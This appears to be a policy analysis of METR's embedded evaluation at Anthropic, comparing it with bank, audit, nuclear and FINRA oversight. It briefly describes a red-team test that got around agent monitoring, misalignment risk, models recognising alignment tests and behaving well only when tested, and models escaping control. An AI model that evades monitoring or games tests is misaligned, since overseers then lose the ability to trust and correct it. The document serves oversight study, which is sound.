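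Only the largest banks have resident examiners, so the practice does less than ordinary paperwork to protect them from small competitors. It might still give them an advantage if customers took it as a sign of government approval. AI companies could benefit in the same way, since a business choosing between two models may prefer the one whose maker has evaluators in its offices, regardless of what they have concluded.

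A legal requirement to admit evaluators would be harder on a small AI company than on a large one. Anthropic can easily find desks, secure computers and staff time for six evaluators. A company with 60 employees would have one evaluator for every ten of them, and its best engineers might spend a large part of the week answering questions. Anthropic wants a law that would impose embedded evaluators on its competitors, so it has a commercial interest in how lawmakers handle the burden on small companies.

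Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain revenue, as California's SB 53 does from its main duties. But size thresholds can delay oversight, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision program from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Officials also worried that examiners would apply the large-bank rules too early, so examiners held back as the bank approached the threshold. Once the bank crossed it, the new supervisory team needed time to understand the bank, and the rules gave the bank a long period to adjust.

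A fast-growing AI company could pass through the same gap even more quickly, because it can train a dangerous model before it has sold much. A threshold based on its models' abilities, or on the computing power used to train them, would bring evaluators in sooner. The evaluators would also need to start work before the company reached that threshold, while its managers could still easily change their plans.

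## What has METR's work at Anthropic found so far?

In the fall of 2026 METR published three reports about risk at Anthropic. It agreed that the company's summer models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but mainly because they weren't capable enough. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and thought the company might have crossed one of its warning thresholds by July. METR did most of this work before Anthropic announced the embedded team, under terms that gave Anthropic more control over what METR could publish.

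### Findings from the spring

METR had tested Anthropic's internal systems before. In March, it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to get around some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A short, deliberate attempt to break one control is a lot like a bank examiner's targeted examination. In the fall, METR and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran a similar test at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

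In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people inside the company used Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research on that scale.

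One of METR's objections was that Anthropic's argument dealt only with AI taking over research completely, when AI could speed research up a great deal before then. METR asked Anthropic to report evidence that would reveal such a speed-up earlier. Six months later, METR published its own estimate of it.

### The October review

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August Risk Report for the review they published on October 20, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had a veto over the review but redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all its conclusions. That is mildly reassuring, although reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

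The Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. The most capable was an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

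Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the "low" rating on several claims. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly. It also thought undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behavior. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and only a little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the available methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

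A bank in a similar position might have poor controls over its traders but give them very little money to trade with. An examiner could honestly report that the bank was safe this year, but would want the controls fixed before the bank raised the traders' limits. METR's agreement with Anthropic is also temporary, because it depends on limits that Anthropic is working to remove.

Better tests for misalignment would help, but they are getting harder to design. Anthropic lists as one weakness of its own argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that recognizes a test of its honesty can behave well just for the test. METR's *Notes* for November 16 describe a study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds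 apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave the evaluators free tokens, which they used mostly to analyze data.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as fixing a known bug in a program. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

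The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| How METR estimated the pace | Multiple of the earlier pace | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
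| Overall judgment of most staff | about 2 | about 24 |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 | about 23 |
| Index scores, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | about 13 to 35 |
| Index scores, with every developer's models included | 1.4 | about 17 |

The main analysis has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the effect of choosing different models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from changing an assumption about how hard the test questions are. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

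METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A fairly slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was. However, data on newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

All these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic has probably sped up. The published benchmark figures are much weaker evidence that it has doubled its pace than that it has sped up at all, and METR also relied on material it could not publish. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

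METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, that would mean Anthropic would have sped up by about 20 percent without AI. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the answer.

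Those staff said in informal Slack polls that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, the overall gain could be much smaller. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, five to write the code and five to run it. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the experiment still takes about 5.4 days, which is less than twice as fast.

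One researcher was more specific, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. This is plausible, but the extra ideas help only if some of them are good.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic left METR's main conclusions intact but removed most of the best evidence for them. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. From the table and the notes in the text, readers can at least see where Anthropic made every redaction that mattered to the conclusions.

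Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Outside experts could have helped most with this kind of material, so it mattered more that only a few people had read it than if the evidence had been clear.

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make the assessment harder for outsiders to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the material was commercially sensitive.

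This argument has some merit, because Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, and publishing details of how Anthropic was speeding up would have worked against that. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material a rival could have used. A growth rate, for example, may be much less useful to a competitor than the method behind the growth.

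METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". But in October 2025, METR judged that the redactions in an early Anthropic Risk Report were justified on balance.

### Did the embedded team do this work?

METR worked on the acceleration assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic announced the embedded team on October 15, when about four-fifths of that period had passed. Some of the team's six members may well have taken part in the assessment, but its findings did not come from a six-person team with the access Anthropic described in October.

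On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, done under "an unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment". Anthropic had supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten working days of API access. The November assessment probably came under the same agreement or a closely related one, since it dealt with the same subject, was also unpaid and was already under way.

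An older agreement would also explain why Anthropic could redact any non-public information in November, even though it had announced in October that it would redact only certain categories. Jurkovic and colleagues, whose review also predated the new arrangement, wrote that they expected different terms for future work.

| METR's work | Anthropic's control over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final version |
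| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | Could stop publication or redact any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 5 | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the best evidence removed |
| Review of the automated research section, November 5 | Could redact any non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered |
| Work under the terms announced October 15 | Can redact certain categories | No report published by December 5 |

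Narrower terms might not have let METR publish much more of the November evidence, because the announced categories include confidential intellectual property, which would often cover information that could speed up a competitor. The change will mean more if Anthropic interprets the categories strictly, but nobody can judge that until METR publishes something under them.

### The warning threshold

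METR's other November report reviewed the August Risk Report's section on automated research, and Anthropic had the same right to redact it. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic noted in the new Risk Report that it had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous one. In the public version of the August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

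Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

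Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it gave readers a reassuring conclusion without saying that the judgment was close. Outsiders could not have noticed the omission, because Anthropic expressed its doubt only in the private version. The omission is the best example so far of what an evaluator with inside access can tell the public, and METR could report it despite Anthropic's broad right to redact.

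Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold. In its amended share-offering filing of November 10, it based this conclusion on expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Nothing public shows that METR's findings caused the announcement. They could have contributed, since METR's evaluators had spent eleven weeks discussing the subject with Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic had to read the reports before publication to decide what to redact. But two other facts could also explain the timing. Anthropic had already written in private that it might be above a factor of two, and it was about to sell shares to the public, so its lawyers would have wanted investors to know about something so important.

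Anthropic's stated reason also does not address METR's view that the company might have crossed the threshold by July 15. By relying on expectations about future models, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold in November without conceding that its August report should have reached that conclusion. Anthropic made this decision itself, whereas the agency would decide if a bank and its examiner disagreed about whether a rating should have fallen in July.

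### How early was the warning?

Anthropic had justified resident examiners on the grounds that they notice in advance when a bank's risk-taking might endanger the public. METR's review of the July 15 models was published on November 5, about sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its earlier pace, it made progress in those weeks that would previously have taken more than seven months. By then, METR had also finished pre-release evaluations of two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

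The acceleration assessment was more current, because it described Anthropic as of October and appeared a week after the work ended. Anthropic had already reported signs of acceleration in August, and Amodei had made it the first reason for slowing down in his September essay. METR added an estimate from people Anthropic does not pay, an account of how uncertain that estimate was, and the news that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public.

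Anthropic's managers may have heard METR's concerns weeks before anyone else. Bank examiners mostly provide this kind of early private notice, which can be enough if the bank's managers act on it. Anthropic's response to METR's criticism of its monitoring is the more useful test of whether the company acts on such notice, because it can fix its monitoring without slowing its research.

As of December 5, the November assessment was the most recent study of Anthropic featured on METR's homepage. Anthropic had announced the embedded team only seven weeks earlier, so the first of the quarterly reports that GovAI recommends would not have been due until January.

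## Which other forms of oversight does the arrangement resemble?

METR used to warn people not to think of it as an overseer. A METR staff member later explained in a forum discussion that its May 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, was meant to dispel the idea that METR had "official oversight relationships with all the labs" and would speak up if anything really concerning was happening. METR couldn't promise to evaluate every major company's models at short notice, but the staff member thought that companies' reluctance to share access was the bigger obstacle. One of the less demanding remedies they suggested was for a company to let a METR employee work inside it and observe its processes.

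Anthropic has now done this with six people and given METR a right to publish. METR still has no official role, because no law or government agency gave it the job.

### Internal compliance

A compliance department checks that a company's employees follow the law and the company's policies. Its staff review new products, investigate complaints, and report to senior managers and often to a committee of directors. The company sets the staff's pay and can dismiss them.

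Hill thought evaluators would resemble this kind of department if the company chose them and could ignore their findings. According to 凤凰网, she added that AI leaders seemed to want someone to look behind the curtain and then tell the public that everything was fine. METR's team does look behind the curtain, but "everything was fine" is a poor description of what it told the public. In October, METR said publicly that it gave Anthropic's safeguards little of the credit for the low risk.

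In one respect, a compliance department can be stronger than METR. Many banks let compliance officers block a transaction or delay a new product until someone fixes a problem. Managers can revoke this power, but officers can normally use it. If Anthropic gave its own compliance staff a similar power and they found that nobody was monitoring one research group's AI agents, they could stop the agents immediately, whereas METR's evaluators would have to ask someone else to do it.

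### Financial auditors

Companies publicly traded in the United States must have an independent accounting firm audit their annual accounts. The auditors test samples of transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and at larger companies examine the controls meant to prevent errors. They publish a short opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, will not normally accept accounts that the auditor has rejected.

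Companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year, after using misleading accounts to hide its debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes independent directors, rather than executives, responsible for hiring the auditor. The Act also forbids auditors to sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar those that do poor work.

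Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, told CNBC that AI evaluators' conflicts of interest are nothing new. Auditors must challenge the work of the clients who pay them, so they always feel some tension between independence and self-preservation. She pointed out that the law now allows regulators to hold auditors accountable.

METR has less of this conflict because it takes no cash from Anthropic, but no regulator inspects its work. Accenture's work isn't inspected by a regulator either, and Accenture does have the conflict because Anthropic pays it. The two companies are also business partners, which would disqualify a firm from auditing Anthropic's accounts. Auditors' rules would affect METR's staffing too. Joe Benton recently left Anthropic's research staff to work on embedded evaluation at METR, 凤凰网 reports. An accountant who made the same move could not take part in an audit covering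 any of the time they had worked at Anthropic.

Ho's other concern was technical competence, because few people can check both an AI system and the process that produced it. An accountant can trace a reported sale to a payment in a bank account, but an evaluator who thinks a model is honest has no equally solid evidence to check that judgment against. Sarbanes-Oxley would therefore be a good source of rules about independence, but accounting has no method that METR could use for the hardest part of its job.

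As a public company, Anthropic already needs an outside auditor to check its revenue. No federal law requires an outsider to check Claude.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. It started the program in the late 1970s and expanded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The inspectors watch the control room, check repairs and attend meetings. They work for the NRC, which limits how long they can stay at one plant.

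Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules have long required a nuclear plant's owner to give resident inspectors a rent-free office and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The owner must also ensure that staff do not warn one another when an inspector arrives. Anthropic's promise of desks and employee-like access closely resembles the office and access requirements, but Anthropic made the promise voluntarily.

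The NRC also publishes its inspectors' reports, normally every quarter, leaving out sensitive security information. It grades findings by color from green, the least serious, through white and yellow to red, and inspects a plant more often as serious findings accumulate. By contrast, even a bank's depositors can't read its examination report. Since Anthropic wants METR's conclusions to reach the public, nuclear inspection would have been a better precedent on this point than bank examination.

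The two arrangements differ most in their legal force. A reactor cannot run without an NRC license, and the license specifies what operators must do when important equipment fails. If a backup generator stays out of service beyond a fixed time, for instance, they must shut the reactor down, so an inspector who finds the broken generator doesn't have to persuade anyone that it matters.

Even so, nuclear inspection has failed badly. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel until only a lining about a centimeter thick held back the high-pressure water. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks there and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers found the hole in March 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense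 had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC had inspectors on site and the power to close the plant, but its officials also had to be willing to use that power.

### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves the rules and hears appeals, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court.

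Several powerful people want something similar for AI. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) lists among them Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who reportedly helped draft a plan. The body Thomas describes would cover any developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level only a handful of models have reached. Its examiners would review everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and models would have to pass safety tests even if the developer used them only internally.

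Providers of computing power would pay for the body and pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Thomas expects each AI engineer to cost about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to let a government agency pay.

Developers would elect some board members, but independent members would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas also thinks competition would encourage enforcement, since each developer wants someone to scrutinize its rivals. That seems right when a rule costs one company more than another, but the companies might all prefer a weak rule. Thomas would address this by letting the supervising agency write a rule itself if the industry body misses a deadline or writes a poor rule.

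METR differs from FINRA in that it writes no rules and has no member companies, but it could conduct examinations for a body like FINRA. METR would then send its findings to people with authority over Anthropic, and Anthropic would no longer decide whether METR's evaluators returned the next year.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access | Power | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team | Anthropic, by contract | Donors | Like an employee's, with exceptions | None over decisions | Reports, with redactions |
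| Compliance department | The company | The company | What managers allow | What managers delegate | None |
| Financial auditor | Independent directors | The company | Accounts and related records | Can refuse a clean opinion | A short annual opinion |
| Nuclear resident inspector | The NRC | Mostly fees from license holders | Like an employee's, by law | The NRC can order a shutdown | Regular reports |
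| FINRA examiner | FINRA | Member firms | Records and staff, by rule | FINRA can fine or expel | Disciplinary actions |

### What bank-style supervision would require

METR could become the equivalent of a bank supervisor only if a law required every frontier developer to admit evaluators and show them what they ask for. A better contract would not be enough. Under such a law, evaluators would keep their access after a dispute with a developer, and a company could not avoid scrutiny by never inviting them.

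Someone other than the company would also have to choose the evaluators. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who warned of "audit washing", told CNBC that an independent body should decide who is qualified, what they may examine and where they must send their findings. She compared the present arrangement to a company asking a friend to check its homework.

The evaluators would need binding standards to apply, perhaps modeled on a reactor license. A standard might bar AI agents from working for more than an hour without monitoring. It would be crude and need frequent updates, but an evaluator could establish a violation without proving that a catastrophe was likely.

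Finally, somebody would need a duty to act on the findings. Financial auditors already have a version of this. If they report to a company's directors that managers have failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the directors must inform the SEC within one business day, and if they don't, the auditor must. METR doesn't have to report to anyone in government, and no official has to respond to what it publishes.

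Congress probably could not give METR final authority over AI models. Thomas explains that constitutional doctrine prevents a private body's rules from taking effect without government approval, and a private veto over models would raise similar problems. It would be more natural for METR to supply evidence to an agency that could issue orders, roughly as resident bank examiners do.

### How far current laws and bills go

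Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, agreed in September that the company can't be the judge of its own safety. Amodei also said of the hundreds of pages Anthropic publishes on its models that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

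Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Because they are yearly, they are closer to an accountant's work than to a resident examiner's. If AI keeps improving at its present pace, a developer could train and replace several models between audits.

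In June, Anthropic proposed a federal framework with fairly strong protections. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, was weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The requirement would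 cover disasters that involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that threaten either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

That reporting duty is a step toward bank supervision, because an official would hear about the danger directly. But it would do little about the unmonitored research agents. A gap in monitoring makes a disaster harder to notice but doesn't make one imminent, so the evaluator might have nothing to report. The 72-hour period also starts only when the assessment ends, which could be months after the discovery.

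The department could not stop a model itself and would have to persuade a federal judge, who would not defer to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim found some parts of the draft better than its main rival in the House, the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research.

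The FRONTIER Act, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set licensing requirements for evaluators and let the government stop the deployment of risky models. Senators are negotiating a separate bill, and Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft included a legal duty of care for AI companies. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override SB 315, so Congress could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

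Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the criticism in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators. He added that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. One of those ideas was embedded evaluation, which Amodei included in his principles for a law in November, along with what *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves.

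### The case against stronger powers

Hill herself does not think banking is an ideal model. She told CNBC that bank supervisors had failed to prevent major collapses, and that the expense of continuous supervision favors large companies over new competitors. This objection is awkward for Anthropic, which is now a large company. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic may profit from the rules even if it wants them for good reasons. Thomas's threshold would reduce the harm to small companies, since a company that can afford to train a model on that scale can probably afford an examiner.

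Political control is a harder problem. Thomas writes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency supervising AI would follow the party in power. An official who could halt a model could use that power to punish a company for criticizing the government or to help its rival. Thomas proposes a private board whose members the president can't dismiss, though the agency overseeing the board would still answer to the president.

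In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. The government can therefore already block a model, but it has no published standards or predictable process for doing so. A law that set them could restrain officials as well as companies.

Cimino defended the draft bill's reliance on a judge as protection against abuse. Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is possible but thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterward, because some AI accidents can't be undone. Banking law already lets a regulator do this in an emergency by issuing a temporary order that binds a bank before any court has reviewed it.
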